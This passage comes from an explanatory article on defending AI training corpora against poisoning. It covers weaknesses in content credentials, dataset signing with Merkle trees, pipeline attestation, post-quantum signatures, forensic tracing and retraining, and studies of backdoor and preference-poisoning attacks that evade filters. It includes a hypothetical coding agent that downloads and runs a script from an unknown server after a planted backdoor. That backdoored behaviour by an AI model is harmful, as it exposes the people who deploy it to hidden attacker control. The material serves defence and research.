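Phones have a similar weakness. In August 2026, *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality* (Buchanan, 2026) showed that someone with full control of an Android phone's software could make it sign an image that never came from its camera. Buchanan, a security researcher, published an AI-generated picture with a valid credential describing it as an unedited photo from Google's Pixel Camera app, which has the highest security rating that C2PA's conformance programme defines. Google acknowledged the weakness but declined to fix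 it, saying that a real remedy would require an impractical redesign of the operating system.

The stop sign attack doesn't need this weakness, because it works with photographs from an unmodified phone. But somebody has to take each of those photographs, whereas a compromised phone could sign thousands of generated files automatically. Revocation is also less useful against a compromised phone, because the signing key never leaves it and other people may not notice the compromise.

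### Time-stamps and bytes outside the signature

A time-stamp helps rule out recent poison only if its date is reliable. Researchers have found two ways to make a validator accept a wrong time, and one is much more useful to an attacker.

Golaszewski and colleagues showed that someone can remove a file's time-stamp and attach another. Nothing in the signed data refers to the original time-stamp, so validators display the new date without a warning. This could do a lot of damage in a court case about when somebody signed a photo, but much less to a training corpus, provided the builder accepts time-stamps only from trusted services. An honest service stamps the moment at which it receives a request, so a replacement can only make a file look newer. An attacker therefore couldn't use one to gain trust for a new poisoned photo, though an old photo might lose some trust it deserved.

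The other method exploits exclusion ranges, the parts of a file that the signer leaves out of the hash. In photos from Google's Pixel 10 Pro, for example, the range includes the GPS position, and Golaszewski and colleagues changed the position in one photo that still passed validation. This doesn't affect a model that trains only on the pixels, but if a builder uses the location to write captions, an attacker could cause a picture of one city to be labeled with the name of another and keep the camera's signature.

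A malicious signer can go much further and exclude the entire file from the manifest's hash, so that neither the signature nor the time-stamp covers any of the image. For *How to Hack Time, With C2PA*, Buchanan (2026) photographed a lottery ticket, signed the photo this way and obtained a genuine time-stamp several hours before the draw. After the draw, Buchanan edited the winning numbers into the picture. The signature and time-stamp remained valid, and none of the validation tools Buchanan could find gave a warning.

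An attacker could use a false date to make a new poisoned image look older than the campaign it belongs to. If the builder gives old material a weight of 4 and recent material from open sites a weight of 0.1, the false date could increase the image's exposures by a factor of 40.

C2PA can't ban exclusions outright because some formats need them. In PNG, for example, adding a manifest changes checksums elsewhere in the file. Buchanan suggests that the specification should list which parts of each format a signer may exclude and require validators to enforce the list. A builder can already do something similar by comparing the excluded ranges with the position of the manifest. If the ranges cover anything beyond the manifest and the few bytes that the format requires, the pipeline should treat the file as unsigned and ignore its time-stamp.

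### Validators that disagree and credentials that expire

Validators also disagreed about the Nikon forgery. When Golaszewski and colleagues checked Horshack's image after Nikon had revoked the certificate, Adobe's Inspect tool accepted the signature and Verifieddit rejected it, but neither showed that the certificate had been revoked. Both tools had passed the conformance programme, which relies largely on what companies report about their own products and does not include a source code review. The programme also sets no security requirements for validators. A product's certification is therefore a poor reason to give its files a higher trust weight.

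Disagreements like this would change the contents of a corpus that accepts only signed files, because switching validators could add or remove thousands of items. The builder should use one validator for the whole corpus and run a second on a sample. If the two disagree about a file, it is safer to treat it as unsigned.

Credentials can also stop validating as they age. An image from a pilot project run by Arizona's Secretary of State passed validation in January 2025 but failed a year later, although nobody had changed the file. This can make a dataset hard to reproduce, though it gives attackers no new way to insert poisoned samples. A builder who validates the same stored files again two years later may get a different set of signed items. Saving the validation result at the time of the crawl solves this problem, as long as the builder still checks for later revocations.

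### What C2PA has promised and changed

C2PA's specification makes two security claims: a validator can detect tampering with the credential, and it can detect changes to the parts of the file covered by the hash. Golaszewski and colleagues conclude that the specification meets neither, mainly because an attacker with a revoked key can still produce files that pass validation. It also fails three goals that they set themselves: a signer and a validator should agree on the time of signing, validators should agree with each other, and the signature should cover every bit of the file. C2PA never claimed to meet these three goals, so these failures show that its credentials offer less than people may assume. The team found no fault in the underlying cryptography, only in how the specification combines it.

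After the 2025 upload test, C2PA's executive chair, Andrew Jenks, told The Washington Post that the industry "must continue evolving our approaches" to make such records available to users. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft report that Jenks co-wrote, evaluates invisible watermarks and fingerprints alongside signed provenance. Watermarks did better than credentials in the upload tests of Rijsbosch and colleagues, but a builder would need very large-scale access to the detectors to use them on a crawl.

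Later versions have fixed only part of this. Google's Pixel 10 Pro and version 2.3 of the specification, from January 2026, adopted some of the improvements Golaszewski and colleagues proposed. Version 2.4, released in April, addressed none of their remaining concerns. Revocation checks were still optional, and an attacker could still replace a time-stamp or change excluded bytes without detection. Version 2.5 came out a week after Buchanan published the lottery test. Before relying on a validator written for version 2.5, a builder should test it on a file with a revoked certificate, one with a replaced time-stamp and one whose hash covers nothing.

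### Three ways to use credentials

The strictest policy is to accept only signed items. It keeps out attackers who can't or won't sign, but it also discards almost everything made before 2023, nearly all text and most pictures that have passed through a social network. It would also exclude work by people who remove credentials for their own safety. The World Privacy Forum explains in its technical review of C2PA that cameras and editing software create much of this metadata automatically, and that a photographer working under a repressive government may have good reason to delete it.

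Requiring signatures makes more sense in a small, closed collection. Suppose a hospital group trains a model on scans from ten partner clinics. It can ask all ten to sign their files and accept only their certificates, without using C2PA's public trust list. The group would then reject a stranger's signed phone photo, and it could treat a missing signature as a warning because every genuine file should have one.

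A more moderate policy is to keep unsigned items but sample signed ones more often. The builder loses less data, but an attacker who can sign items gets the higher weight for them too, so forged signatures damage this policy most directly.

The third option is to use credentials only to exclude files, such as those signed by known bad signers or labelled as AI output. An attacker then gains nothing by forging a signature, because the forgery at best gets the file treated like an unsigned one. However, the attacker can delete a credential that would get the file excluded. The policy can also miss AI output from honest users, since four of the ten tools that Rijsbosch and colleagues tested attached no credential that the team could verify.

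Blocking a signer may remove the work of many honest users, because the signer is usually a product. If someone misuses a Pixel phone, it is better to treat the affected files as unsigned than to delete every photo signed by the Pixel Camera app. Complete exclusion suits a certificate held by one organisation with a record of publishing poisoned material.

The order of deduplication and filtering also matters. Someone could copy a real photograph, sign the copy as AI-generated and publish it. If deduplication keeps the copy and discards the original, and the builder then excludes declared AI output, the dataset loses both images. Excluding declared AI output before deduplication removes only the mislabeled copy.

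### An example with 1% of images signed

Suppose a builder has 100 million images, 1% of them have valid credentials, and half of those have credentials that label them as AI-made. The 1% is an assumption, since nobody has measured the real share. An attacker has placed 1,000 poisoned images in the collection, the number Carlini and colleagues used for each target in their test on LAION-400M. The attacker either leaves them all unsigned or uses a certificate to sign them all as ordinary photographs.

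The table shows one pass through the data. An image with a weight of 4 counts four times.

| Policy | Images seen in training | Poisoned images seen, if unsigned | Poisoned images seen, if signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore credentials | 100 million | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Accept only signed images | 1 million | 0 | 1,000 |
| Weight signed images 4, unsigned 1 | 103 million | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Weight signed images 1, unsigned 0.1 | 10.9 million | 100 | 1,000 |
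| Exclude declared AI output and known bad signers | 99.5 million | 1,000 | 1,000, or 0 once the builder has blocked the signer |

Accepting only signed images stops an attacker who has no certificate, but it discards 99% of the collection. If the attacker does have a certificate, the filter makes the poisoning worse, because all 1,000 poisoned images remain and their share of the corpus rises from 0.001% to 0.1%. If the builder repeats the remaining million images 100 times to fill the original training run, the model will train on poisoned images 100,000 times.

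Raising the weight of signed images to 4 offers almost no protection, because the model still trains on every unsigned poisoned image once, and on the signed ones four times. Only lowering the weight of unsigned images protects the model. A weight of 0.1 removes 90% of the unsigned poison, but also 89% of the collection. Weights based on the website, the account or the age of a page can reduce poison while losing much less clean data, because they target the sources that strangers can easily change. Lowering the weight of unsigned images penalises 99 million images, since hardly any image is signed.

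The exclusion policy keeps nearly all the data and doesn't reward the attacker for signing, but it doesn't remove any of the 1,000 poisoned images until somebody discovers one. If the attacker signed them all with one certificate, finding one would let the builder identify the other 999.

These results depend heavily on only 1% of images being signed. If half were signed, accepting only signed images would leave 50 million, and the share of signed poison would only double. Requiring signatures would then be reasonable for some builders, if attackers found it hard to get a certificate.

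### What a certificate costs an attacker

Getting a valid signature isn't hard at the moment. Anyone can buy a phone that signs its photographs, and companies can buy certificates for their own products. SSL.com also issues identity certificates to organisations and individuals, according to its *SSL Begins Issuing Production-Ready C2PA-Conformant Certificates* (2026). The number of issuers is growing too. Tauth Labs (2026) announced in January that it had joined the trust list after a "rigorous" conformance process, but that description fits poorly with what Golaszewski's team found in the programme.

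Signed images deserve a higher weight only to the extent that signing raises the attacker's cost per image. Suppose, for illustration, that a phone that can sign images costs $500 and placing an image where a crawler will find it costs 10 cents. An attacker with 1,000 images pays 60 cents for each signed one, six times the cost of an unsigned one. An attacker with 100,000 images pays 10.5 cents, barely more than for an unsigned one. Any one-time cost per image shrinks like this as the attack grows. A fourfold weight might therefore be fair against the small attack but would be far too generous against the large one.

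A cap on the number of images per certificate prevents this. If each phone has its own certificate and the builder gives the higher weight to at most 10 images from each certificate, the attacker pays about $50 for each signed image that gets the higher weight. Placing 1,000 of them would take 100 phones, for a total of about $50,000. The cap fails when all users of a product share one certificate, because 10 images would use up the allowance for everyone. Images from those products should get no extra weight.

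In an open web crawl, credentials are currently best used to exclude files, and unsigned files should otherwise get the weight their source deserves. As an exception, a builder can raise the weight of signed files from publishers known to sign under their own identity, after checking revocation and exclusion ranges. That weight should stay below the limit set for the publisher's site. If a file from such a publisher arrives without its usual signature, the pipeline can hold it back and download the original again. Elsewhere on the web, hardly anything is signed, so a missing credential is no reason to lower a file's weight.

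## Signing the dataset and tracing damage back to a source

A builder can sign the finished corpus even if none of the files in it are signed. Anyone who trains on it can then detect later changes, whether made by the company that hosts it, a contractor who labels it or an employee with write access.

Without such a check, a very small change can go unnoticed. Dahme (2025), in *Poisoned Acoustics*, trained a model to recognise vehicles from about 9,600 sound recordings, then changed 48 labels from "truck" to "car" and trained it again. The attack required only write access to a file of labels. The 48 labels were 0.5% of the dataset but about a quarter of the trucks used in training. Over three repeats, the new models misclassified an average of 95.7% of trucks as cars, yet overall accuracy stayed at 87.6% because trucks made up only 2.7% of the recordings. The exact figures need some caution,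 since one of the larger attacks lists 192 changed labels when the training set held only about 182 trucks.

### A Merkle tree over four shards

Builders store a large corpus in many files, called shards. A Merkle tree combines the hashes of all the shards into a single hash, the root, so that one signature covers everything. The software hashes each shard, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until one value remains:

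parent = SHA-256(left hash followed by right hash)

Real hashes are too long to follow by eye, so this example uses a two-digit fingerprint for each shard. A left value x and a right value y combine into the remainder of 10x + 7y after division by 97. The last column shows the effect of changing one document in shard C.

| Value | Original corpus | One document changed in C |
|---|---|---|
| Shard A | 12 | 12 |
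| Shard B | 45 | 45 |
| Shard C | 61 | 20 |
| Shard D | 33 | 33 |
| A and B combined | 47 | 47 |
| C and D combined | 65 | 43 |
| Root | 52 | 92 |

The builder signs the root, 52. Someone who downloads only shard C can check it without the other three shards. They need the fingerprint of D (33), the combined value for A and B (47), the position of each value in the tree, and the signed root with the builder's public key. They compute 61 from the shard, combine it with 33 to get 65, and combine 47 with 65 to get 52, which matches the signed root. With the altered shard, they would get 92 instead.

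Even an untrusted host can supply the two extra values, but only because real hash functions are so hard to manipulate. In the toy version, a dishonest host could send the altered shard and claim that D's fingerprint is 50, which brings the root back to 52. Nobody knows a practical way to do this with SHA-256. Real trees should also hash files and pairs of hashes slightly differently, so that an attacker can't pass off a pair as a file.

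Checking one of N items with the tree takes about log₂ N hashes. If each document in a corpus of 9.7 billion is an item, that is 34 hashes, or about 1.1 kilobytes, whereas a plain list of all the hashes takes up 310 gigabytes. For a corpus of 10,000 shards, the plain list is only 320 kilobytes, so a builder who never needs to prove anything about a single document can sign the list and skip the tree.

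Checking the whole dataset also takes little compute. Dolma 3's final mix of 5.93 trillion tokens is roughly 24 terabytes of text at four bytes per token. One processor core hashing a gigabyte per second would need about seven hours, and a cluster would need minutes.

### What to include and who should sign

Dahme builds each item in the tree from a recording's identifier, its label and the hashes of its files. Including the label matters because the attack on the truck recordings left every sound file intact. An image corpus needs its captions in the tree for the same reason. A text corpus also needs the configuration file with the sampling weights and the random seed that sets the order of the documents.

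A signature offers no protection if the person who alters the corpus can also use the signing key. The key should therefore be held by someone who can't edit the data, or kept in hardware that requires two people to approve each signature. Dahme also suggests publishing the root in an append-only log, a public record that people can add to but can't delete from. An insider who later signs an altered version can't pass it off as the original.

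Finally, Dahme's training program checks that the root matches before it loads any data, and stops if it doesn't. If days pass between the check and the training run, an insider can change the files, so it is safer to hash each shard as the program reads it. An insider who controls the training program could also delete the check, which is a good reason for a second team to repeat it and keep the result.

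### Credentials for whole datasets

A builder who already handles Content Credentials can use them for the finished dataset. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* describes three arrangements:

- For a dataset in one file, a single credential holds the file's hash.
- For a dataset in many files, a top-level credential lists the files as ingredients, or uses a "collection data hash", which is a list of file addresses with a hash for each.
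- Where the format has no room for a credential, the builder stores it in a separate file next to the data, called a sidecar, with the address of the dataset inside.

The guidance describes the sidecar as the normal case because machine-learning datasets are text or binary files. That is slightly out of date for text, since C2PA has added ways to embed credentials in it, but a sidecar is still the simplest choice for compressed shards. If the builder compresses the data, the uncompressed file's credential can list the compressed file as an ingredient. If a host then recompresses the same text with different settings, the compressed file's hash will no longer match.

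C2PA also recommends separate credentials for the training, test and evaluation parts of a dataset, because an attacker can do harm by moving items between them or changing the order of training. One of its examples lists SHA-1 as the hash function for a file, but researchers have known since 2017 how to make two different files with the same SHA-1 hash, so a builder should use SHA-256 throughout.

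C2PA's advice on datasets has hardly changed since its edition for version 1.4 of the specification. By version 2.2, which Rosenthol (2025) announced on 5 May 2025, C2PA had added sections on fine-tuning and model releases, and newer guidance is nearly identical to that version. Under the added sections, developers list the base model and the fine-tuning dataset as ingredients of a fine-tuned model. For each checkpoint, a copy of the model saved partway through training, they list the previous checkpoint and the data used since. These links help identify which models were trained on a poisoned dataset.

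### Recording every step with Atlas

A signature on the finished corpus gives no protection against an insider who changed the deduplication threshold an hour before signing. Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025), in *Atlas*, describe a system from Intel Labs that produces a signed record of every step instead. For a single step, such as deduplication, it works like this:

1. A program called the attestation client hashes every input and asks a verification service whether the hashes match the expected values.
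2. The step runs inside a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor that isolates its memory from the rest of the machine, including the machine's administrators.
3. The client records which software ran, with which settings.
4. It hashes the outputs and signs the whole record with a key that the trusted hardware generated.
5. It sends the record to an append-only log, which is itself built as a Merkle tree.

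Each record also contains the hashes of its inputs' records, so an auditor can follow the chain from a finished model back to the first recorded dataset. If an insider loosens a filter, the auditor can detect the change by comparing the recorded settings with the approved ones, provided someone approved a set of values beforehand.

The prototype stores its records in C2PA's manifest format and uses Intel TDX for the trusted hardware. Spoczynski and colleagues tested it on two fine-tuning pipelines, for the language model BERT and for BGE reranker, a model that sorts search results by relevance. In preliminary tests, the prototype lengthened training by less than 8%, mostly because of manifest generation. Saving earlier results and running checks in parallel cut verification time by up to half compared with an unoptimised version.

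These results show that such a system can run with tolerable overhead on small jobs. Neither case study involved building a web corpus, and the team gave a theoretical argument for the system's security but reported no attempts to attack it. The design assumes that the hardware has no known flaws, and it doesn't cover physical attacks or attacks that infer secrets from a chip's timing or power use. Support for graphics processors was also limited, which matters because developers train nearly all large models on them.

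Cryptographic proofs could in principle replace trust in hardware. A zero-knowledge proof lets a company show that it carried out a computation correctly without revealing the data. In *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines*, Balan, Learney and Wood (2025) found such proofs for separate stages, including training, but no implementation that covered a whole pipeline. One gap was the stage between the raw data and the final training set, where all of a builder's curation happens.

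### What the other tools sign

Several software security tools do part of this job, and builders can combine them. The descriptions below follow Spoczynski and colleagues, except for the C2PA row.

| Tool | What someone signs | What remains unproven |
|---|---|---|
| OpenSSF Model Signing | The files of a finished model | How anyone made the model, and from what data |
| C2PA dataset credential | A list of dataset files and their hashes | Whether the curation steps ran as described |
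| SLSA | A description of the process that produced a file | Whether the steps before and after it were sound |
| in-toto | A record of each step, which the user compares with a policy on who may do what, and in which order | Whether an authorised person did the step honestly |
| Atlas | A record of each step, with evidence from trusted hardware about the software that ran | Whether the approved software removes poison |

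Sigstore, another project in this area, issues signing credentials and runs a public log of signatures. Atlas builds its own log on Sigstore's.

A small team can start with something much simpler than Atlas. If one person signs the raw crawl, another signs the filtered data and a third signs the sampling configuration, an in-toto policy can require all three signatures in that order. This prevents a single dishonest employee from skipping the filter, but the person who runs the filter can still run it badly.

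### Advice from governments

In guidance published in May 2025, the NSA and its partners support most of these measures. They recommend signing a dataset when it arrives, keeping the record of its origin in a signed, append-only database, and having each person sign the revisions they make. If someone permanently crops or resizes an image, the database should gain a new entry and keep the old one. The training program should verify the database's certificate at the start of each run. If the check fails, the agencies advise stopping the run and auditing the whole database.

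Buyers of datasets and models should also consider requiring formal certification that these products contain no known compromised data. The certificate is only as reliable as the tests behind it, and it doesn't cover backdoors that nobody has found yet.

Souly and colleagues showed experimentally that adding clean training data to outnumber a few poisoned examples does almost nothing against a backdoor with a rare trigger. The NSA and its partners had suggested this defense earlier the same year.

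### Choosing a signature algorithm

The same guidance recommends quantum-resistant signatures for training data. A large enough quantum computer could work out an RSA or elliptic-curve private key from the public key, which would let an attacker sign anything in the builder's name. Dahme points out that signatures on training data may have to stay trustworthy for a decade or more, because later models build on earlier ones. An attacker with the key could forge a record presenting a poisoned dataset as the original. A dated entry in a public log would expose that forgery, as long as the log remains secure. Quantum computers weaken SHA-256 much less, so the Merkle tree doesn't need to change.

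Dahme uses ML-DSA, a post-quantum signature standard that the US standards institute NIST published in 2024. The case for switching from older schemes became more urgent on 5 December 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name any affected algorithm in their joint statement, so outsiders cannot conclude from it that RSA, or any particular elliptic-curve scheme, is unsafe for signing a dataset. They said that NIST's post-quantum standards are not affected, and both plan to move their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027.

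A separate result does concern ML-DSA. According to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption*, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm on 30 November that solves some of the mathematical problems behind ML-DSA faster than earlier methods, but only for keys far larger than anyone uses. At practical key sizes, it is much slower than existing attacks. Anthropic still rates ML-DSA among the strongest schemes available, but the result lowered its long-term confidence in this kind of mathematics. The outside cryptographers who reviewed the work recommended continuing the switch and combining schemes that rest on different mathematics.

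A dataset builder can follow that advice more easily than most. A website needs short signatures because it sends them with every connection, but a corpus needs only its root signed. The builder can sign the root with ML-DSA and again with SLH-DSA, another NIST standard, whose security depends only on hash functions. Together the signatures take up less than 60 kilobytes, and the training program should require both. Schemes that NIST has not yet standardised are a worse choice. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers.

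Official deadlines apply mainly to governments and their suppliers. New purchases for US national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January 2027, and the deadline for federal systems has moved from 2035 to 2030, according to Free Press Journal's *AI Fear*. But the NSA's advice of 2 December is useful to anyone. It includes listing every place where an organisation relies on digital signatures and making sure it can replace the algorithms, according to MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*. For a corpus, that means recording the algorithm's name with each signature and keeping the data, so the builder can sign the same root again with a new scheme.

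### Poison that was there before the signature

A signed pipeline also preserves any poison that entered before signing, and every later check will still pass. C2PA's suggestion that a model trained on protected data and software can make "secure predictions" doesn't account for this. Atlas has the same limit, because its records can show that the approved filter ran on the approved crawl, but not whether that crawl contained poison.

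The signed record is still useful after someone notices a model misbehaving, because it shows exactly which documents the model was trained on, and nobody can have removed evidence from it undetected.

### From a bad answer to the documents behind it

Suppose a company's coding agent starts downloading and running a script from an unknown server. Investigators save the model, the prompts and the outputs, then search the training corpus for the server's address. A suffix array, the sorted list that deduplication uses to find repeated passages, can also find every occurrence of a phrase. *OLMoTrace* (2025) uses a related index to match a model's output word for word against trillions of training tokens within a few seconds. At 8 bytes per token, though, a suffix array for Dolma 3's final mix would take up about 47 terabytes.

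Exact search works well for an unusual address or trigger. It helps much less when a model outputs random gibberish and nobody knows what triggered it, because the gibberish doesn't repeat the training text. A model's false outputs about a topic may come from hundreds of differently worded claims, so investigators should also search by meaning, using embeddings.

Influence estimates can rank the candidates that a search returns. They approximate how the model would have changed if one document had counted slightly more in training:

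change in loss on the bad answer ≈ −ε · g(answer)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(document)

Loss is higher when the model assigns the answer a lower probability. Each g is a gradient, which measures how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss on that text. H describes how those effects change as the parameters change, and ε is the small extra weight. A strongly negative result means the document made the bad answer more likely. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) made such estimates practical for models of up to 52 billion parameters by approximating H.

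The method needs a gradient for each document, and computing these for the whole corpus takes about as much compute as a full pass of training, so it makes more sense to search first and estimate the influence of perhaps 100,000 candidates. The estimates can also be misleading when many documents contribute to the same behaviour. If 500 documents planted a backdoor, the model would have learned it without any one of them, so investigators should look for groups of similar documents with moderate scores as well as single documents with high ones.

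*Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022) traces a known misclassification back to groups of training samples. It clusters the samples by their effect on the model's parameters, then uses a fast approximation of removing a cluster from training to test whether the model would still make the error. If it would, the cluster probably did not cause the error, and the method removes it from the suspects. This repeats until only the suspected poison remains. Across six attacks on image and malware classifiers, at least 98.4% of the samples it identified were poisoned, and it found at least 96.8% of the poisoned samples.

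If the method did equally well on 500 poisoned documents, it would miss 16 and wrongly flag about 8 harmless ones. In experiments by Souly and colleagues, even 100 poisoned documents failed to plant a backdoor. But the method was tested on classifiers with small training sets, so the result doesn't show that it would work on a language model's pretraining data.

### From the documents to their source

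The first search rarely finds every poisoned document. Suppose it finds 40 documents that mention the server, and the record made at collection shows they came from 12 websites, all registered in the same week. The investigators can then retrieve every document from those websites, look for other sites with the same registration date and server, and read what the crawler stored from them. This might bring the total to 300, including documents that give the address in pieces or mention only the trigger.

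Without that record, the investigators have only the extracted text. They can delete the 40 documents and retrain, but the other 260 will still be there, enough to plant a simple backdoor again. They will learn this only after paying for the new training run. They also can't block the source, so the next crawl might collect the same pages.

The response depends on what the source turns out to be:

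- If the attacker owns the site, the builder should remove all its pages.
- If someone broke into an honest site, the builder can remove only the pages collected while the intruder had control, and replace them with earlier copies.
- If the poison was in comments, the builder can remove the comments and keep the articles, then check other pages that use the same comment system.
- If the raw file is clean and the training text isn't, someone changed it inside the pipeline. The signed records of each step should show where the two first differ.

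The builder should also restore any clean originals that deduplication discarded in favour of a poisoned copy.

Deleting poisoned documents conflicts with the append-only record. The NSA and its partners accept that builders sometimes need to delete old material. A builder can delete a document's text from the corpus but keep its hash, its source and the reason for deletion. The builder should also keep a few poisoned copies in restricted storage for testing later filters. The cleaned corpus then gets a new root and signature, while the old root stays in the log so that auditors can still tell which models used the poisoned version.

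### Retraining from an earlier checkpoint

Removing poisoned documents from the dataset doesn't change a model that has already learned from them. The most reliable remedy is to go back to a checkpoint saved before the model saw any of them and train again on the cleaned data. This can save very little computation compared with training from scratch. If 250 poisoned documents are spread at random through the training run, the first will on average appear after 0.4% of it, so the last clean checkpoint would be from near the start.

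A checkpoint already trained on some poisoned documents may be good enough to retrain from. In the two largest models that Souly and colleagues trained, the backdoor began to appear after roughly 100 to 125 poisoned documents. A checkpoint from 20% of the way through would have been trained on about 50 of the 250, and clean training afterwards should weaken any effect they had. Nobody has tested this kind of rollback at scale, so the developer would have to test the retrained model for the backdoor.

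The developer can avoid much more retraining if the poison came from a source used only near the end. If they added a set of forum pages in the last tenth of training, they have to repeat only that tenth. To know when a source was used, the developer needs a record of the order of the training documents, or the random seed that reproduces it.

A rough calculation gives the cost. Training takes about 6 operations per parameter per token, so a model of 13 billion parameters trained on 260 billion tokens needs

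6 × 13 billion × 260 billion ≈ 2 × 10²² operations

Repeating 80% of this would take about 11,000 processor-hours on graphics processors that each perform 400 trillion useful operations per second. At $2 an hour, that would cost about $22,000. Repeating the last tenth would cost less than $3,000. For the largest commercial models, the cost would be thousands of times higher, and the developer would also have to repeat the post-training.

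Once investigators know the trigger, developers who can't afford this or need a fix within days can train the model to respond normally to the trigger, as Souly and colleagues did. The fix works only for that trigger, and the same attacker may have planted others.

Another option is machine unlearning, which tries to remove the effect of particular training items without retraining from scratch. Balan and colleagues describe zero-knowledge proofs that a company has carried out an unlearning procedure. These proofs would help a customer who doubts that the company ran the procedure, but the procedure itself might leave part of the backdoor in place.

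Other people may already have fine-tuned the poisoned model, and their versions can keep the backdoor. If those versions have credentials that name the original model as an ingredient, the developer can identify them and warn their owners. If someone has removed the credential or never made one, the developer can only publish the hashes of the affected files and a description of the trigger, and hope users see this information.

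## Testing a cleaned dataset for poison that filters miss

After cleaning a corpus, a builder must decide whether the data is safe enough to train on, without a known bad answer to trace back to its source. Content filters, small trial models and audits of the finished model can all inform that decision, but none can show that the corpus contains no poison.

| Test | What a pass shows | What it leaves open |
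|---|---|---|
| Running content filters over the data | The corpus contains little poison of the kinds the filter can recognise | Whether it contains poison that reads like ordinary text |
| Training small models with and without a suspect source | The source doesn't noticeably change the behaviour tested, at that model size | Whether it plants a behaviour with an unknown trigger, or one that only larger models learn |
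| Auditing the finished model | The model behaved normally on the questions asked | How it behaves on other questions |

A pass means more if the builder decides beforehand what the test has to catch. Suppose an attacker trying to plant a simple backdoor gets 500 documents past the earlier steps. The filter then has to remove at least 80% of them, as calculated earlier. The builder can check this by adding harmless imitations to a copy of the corpus, much like the markers used to estimate inclusion. If the filter finds all of 300 imitations, the builder can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of such documents, or about 5 of the 500. The result applies only to poison that resembles the imitations.

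### Poison that simple checks catch

In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) wrote poisoned passages that taught a model to give a secret response to a secret prompt, so that dataset owners could prove somebody had trained on their text. The training data contained neither the prompt nor the response, so a search for the response would have found nothing. For models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, poisoning less than 0.005% of the training tokens was enough, and benchmark scores hardly changed.

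The passages were easy to spot because they were strings of unrelated words and word fragments. An NVIDIA quality classifier rated all of them as low quality. The team also measured the passages' perplexity and concluded that a perplexity filter would remove them. But they gave no perplexity figures for clean text, so it is unclear how much good data such a filter would discard. The team had not tried to disguise the passages and warned that further work could make them harder to detect.

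Simple checks also did well on several older attacks that *Phantom Transfer* used for comparison. A word-frequency filter and a language-model judge each found every example that contained an odd trigger word. In another test, GPT-5 received a full description of two attacks that hide answers to multiple-choice questions in innocent-looking replies. It removed all 1,035 poisoned examples from each attack and kept all 1,035 clean ones.

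These checks take little enough compute to run on any corpus, but an attacker can write poison more carefully to evade them. In *SteganoBackdoor*, Xue, Zhang and Xie (2025) found that fluent poison often still worked after they applied several data filters together.

### Rewriting text before training

Rewriting web pages with a language model can destroy poison that filters miss. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf and colleagues planted four kinds of poison in pages that had passed all the quality filters, using 257 to 310 pages for each kind. They then had GPT-4o-mini rephrase every paragraph in the style of Wikipedia.

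| Planted text | Pages on which it survived |
|---|---|
| Gibberish answer after a trigger | 1.2% |
| Repeated instruction after a trigger | 1.0% |
| Trigger attached to a harmful answer | 6.7% |
| The harmful answer itself | 70.0% |
| Claim that one company or product is better than its rival | 65.3% |

At these rates, an attacker would need about 21,000 documents containing gibberish for 250 to survive, but only about 380 containing a false claim. The trigger was a meaningless string of four letters, which a rewriting model would probably treat as a mistake. A trigger that looks like a normal file path, like the one Hu and colleagues used, might survive more often. Graf and colleagues checked only the rewritten text and did not train models on it.

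In *Be Kind, Rewrite*, Halloran and Bhatt (2026) trained models on rewritten data, but only in fine-tuning. They tested five backdoor attacks on four models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded 74.6% of the time on average. Ordinary rewriting reduced this rate to between 40% and 43%, and rewriting reduced it to 30.7% when the rewriting model was also given similar harmless examples from a trusted dataset. Four defences that act during or after training reduced it to between 49% and 72%.

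Halloran and Bhatt also prove, under their assumptions, that the trusted examples make a harmless rewrite more likely, but the proof doesn't give the size of the increase. A backdoor that works 30.7% of the time is still dangerous, so rewriting can't be the only defence.

Rewriting a large corpus also takes a lot of computation. The rewriting model had 8 billion parameters, and processing the 5.93 trillion tokens of Dolma 3's final mix with a model of that size would take about three quarters of the computation needed to train a 7-billion-parameter model on the same text. To reduce this, a builder could rewrite only the least trusted sources. But the rewriting model's output becomes training data, so a compromised model could add poison to every page it rewrites.

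### A preference that survived the filters

*Phantom Transfer*, first published in February 2026, shows how much harm a compromised supplier could do. Draganov, Dur and colleagues fine-tuned models on Alpaca, a public set of 52,000 instructions, with new short answers. In the main tests, a language model the attacker controlled wrote all of these answers. Each looked harmless, for example converting a temperature or defining an API, but models trained on them came to favour the attacker's chosen subject, which was Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin or the United Kingdom.

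The team fine-tuned GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, Gemma-3-12B and OLMo-2-13B. They then asked each model 50 versions of a question such as "Name your favourite president" and counted how often it named the attacker's choice. The table shows averages over the four models and four targets, for data written by Gemma-3.

| Defence applied to the data | Answers naming the attacker's choice |
|---|---|
| None | 51% |
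| Removing a random 10% of examples | 56% |
| Word-frequency filter | 52% |
| Word-frequency filter with a clean version of the dataset for comparison | 53% |
| Language-model judge | 53% |
| Language-model judge that knows the attack and the target | 48% |
| Paraphrasing every answer | 36% |

Models trained on clean data named these targets 0.3% of the time. Removing examples at random should have made almost no difference, so a five-point gap between two rows is probably noise. Only paraphrasing clearly weakened the attack, and it did not always work. In GPT-4.1 mini, paraphrasing cut the preference for Reagan to 24%, but the preference for the United Kingdom was higher than with no defence.

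The judge that was given no information about the attack flagged at most 1.2% of the poisoned examples but 7.8% of a clean dataset, so a builder who relied on its count would have preferred the poisoned data.

The team tested five more defences on GPT-4.1 mini. Four of them look for unusual examples or groups in numerical representations of the text, and they left success rates of 30% to 82%. The fifth was a classifier trained on labelled poison for the same four targets, which no real defender would have. It eliminated the preference for Stalin but left the others at 34% to 56%. The team counts 11 defences in total, including the random removal.

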